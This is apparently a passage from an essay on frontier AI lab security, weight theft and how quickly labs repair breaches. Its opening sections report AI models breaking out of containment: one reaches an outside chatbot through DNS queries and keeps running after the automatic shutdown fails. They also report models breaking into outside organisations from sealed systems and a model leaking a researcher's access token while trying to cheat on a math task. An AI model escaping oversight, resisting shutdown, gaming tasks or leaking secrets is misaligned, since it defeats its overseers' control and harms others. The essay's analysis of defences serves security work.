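After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then gradually let work resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. By August 18 it had strengthened the barriers around higher-risk work and begun removing shared services that might be vulnerable. It had also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its stronger models. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the inference it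 covered. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

These repairs held for 33 days, until September 20, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot by sending questions through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. The monitoring worked much better this time. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

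OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. On November 9 it introduced Control Room, which cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Control Room acts on the system that runs the models, so it works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their programs.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the safeguards now in place. According to 日本時事新聞, frontier models in the research stage train without an internet connection, OpenAI monitors everything they produce, and teams of its strongest models keep trying to break through the barriers.

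OpenAI introduced Control Room 112 days after discovering the attack, a period that included one failed repair. That is almost exactly the interval between Moonshot's two Kimi releases. OpenAI also cut the time needed to notice an escape from weeks to minutes. This gives the second-chance argument some support, though a few weeks without a reported escape is a short test of the latest repairs.

Some of the same repairs would also hinder weight theft, since a terabyte is harder to copy out of a network that can't reach the internet. But the new monitoring mostly covers what models do, so it could miss a person who copies the weights without using a model. Before a release, OpenAI's staff also use new models outside the isolated systems, where the models can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. OpenAI watches especially for models sending out confidential data at that stage.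 Models can also help thieves by accident. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI model published a researcher's GitHub access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task.

### Learning from other people's attacks

The Center for AI Safety reports that after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched for earlier escapes by its own models and found that several had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed systems, as early as April. A publicly reported theft from one lab might likewise prompt the others to search their systems, and so shorten $n$ for all of them, but they would not get that warning if the lab kept the theft secret.

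Anthropic was more defensive about an intrusion by the security start-up Cathedral. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Cathedral said its AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its programme for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Anthropic may be right on both points, but they don't show how quickly it could stop a similar attack.

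On November 2, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to help test the company's defences. A lab learns a lot from invited attackers because they can explain how they got in and try again after the repair.

A lab robbed by a spy would have much less information for repairing its security than OpenAI had after the incidents with its agents. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and announced it, but a spy can copy a lab's weights without disturbing anyone else's systems, so outsiders may not notice. OpenAI could go through its agents' records, repair the weaknesses it found, and test the new barriers by having other models attack them. A lab can't ask a spy which other ways in the spy has found, and it may have lost the records it needs by the time it discovers the theft. Closing the way in also wouldn't recover the weights, whereas OpenAI could end its incidents by stopping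 the agents.

### Brundage's case for protecting less

Brundage argues that labs should concentrate their strongest protection on the weights of their most capable models. He is responding to people he half-jokingly calls "security doomers", who think nobody can protect AI systems from the best state hackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He agrees that a lab can't protect everything and that ideas leak too easily, but he argues that weights are easier to protect. The file is large, and hardly anyone needs to handle it because people can use a model without having its weights.

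He compares weights to the private keys that secure much of the internet. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe even though billions of people rely on them. For its most sensitive models, a lab could require several people to approve any transfer of weights. It could also fit equipment at both ends of every data-centre cable to let through only approved kinds of traffic, up to a daily limit. Less sensitive models could have looser rules.

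The limit on traffic could delay a thief by months. Suppose a service sends out 100 million answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long. At about four bytes a token, that is 400 gigabytes a day, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in two and a half days. A thief who could hide in only 1% of that traffic would need 250 days, or about eight months. By then, a rival seven months behind would probably have an equally good model. Compressing the weights would shorten the wait. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

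Brundage wants stealing weights to cost much more than recreating them. He notes that the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and expects training runs to cost more than that soon, if they don't already. A state might therefore think it a bargain to spend a billion dollars stealing a two-billion-dollar model. If the cost of matching the model fell fourfold in a year, as in Ord's earlier estimate, the same operation would then cost twice as much as recreating the model. By that measure, a lab could gradually relax its protection of older models, except those that could still help someone cause a disaster.

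The proposal fits the evidence that unreleased models are worth the most to a rival. The main difficulty is knowing early enough which models need the strongest protection. In August, OpenAI reserved its strictest safeguards for Astra and for work related to hacking, which is close to what Brundage recommends. But it had started training and testing Astra before it concluded that the model might be Critical. 11 days later, it still had not moved a significant number of Astra workloads to the stricter systems. A thief already inside the network would have had time to act before the move.

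Concentrating security on weights also leaves the lab's methods less protected. Brundage accepts this because a rival can use the methods only if it has enough chips. The choice harms a lab more if China steals the methods than if a criminal gang does.

### Paying now or later

People who regard a theft as a time-limited loss have the best case for delaying repairs, because current models are less dangerous than later ones will be and security may become cheaper. But this case holds only for repairs that a lab can finish quickly. If the decisive model is 18 months away, a lab could put off a two-month improvement for well over a year, but it is already a year late in starting a 30-month one. Labs should therefore start with the repairs that take longest, even if they aren't the most urgent against today's attackers. They also need to pay for detection now, because the second-chance argument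 fails if nobody notices the theft.

People who expect a theft near the research-automation threshold to be decisive prioritize prevention. Because the lab may not get a warning from an earlier theft, they would pay for isolated storage and trustworthy hardware now and accept that some of the money may be wasted.

If stolen weights mainly speed up the thief's own development, waiting does harm at every generation, because each theft can help the thief catch up a little. This favours protecting every frontier model well now over protecting one later model almost perfectly. It also strengthens the case for spending money to protect methods.

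Competition makes it harder to act on any of these views, since a lab that spends more on security than its rivals may fall behind them. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to pay for shared research, especially on confidential computing and free, well-documented software that lets staff use and fine-tune models without being able to copy them. OpenAI's acceptance of a 20% monitoring cost suggests that a leading company will accept substantial safety costs after a public embarrassment, but it is less clear that one would do so before anything had gone wrong.

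OpenAI has given two reasons to act early, though neither is specifically about theft. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give defenders an advantage over attackers. If so, a lab that waits may have to make the same repairs when thieves are better equipped. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If that documentation had to include evidence that thieves couldn't take the weights, a lab would have to secure a dangerous model before it finished training it.

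A lab that couldn't provide such evidence would have to stop, and its competitors might not. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. A joint slowdown would give every participating lab more time to repair its security without handing the lead to a competitor. It would work less well if a government outside the agreement had already stolen a model that could do the research.
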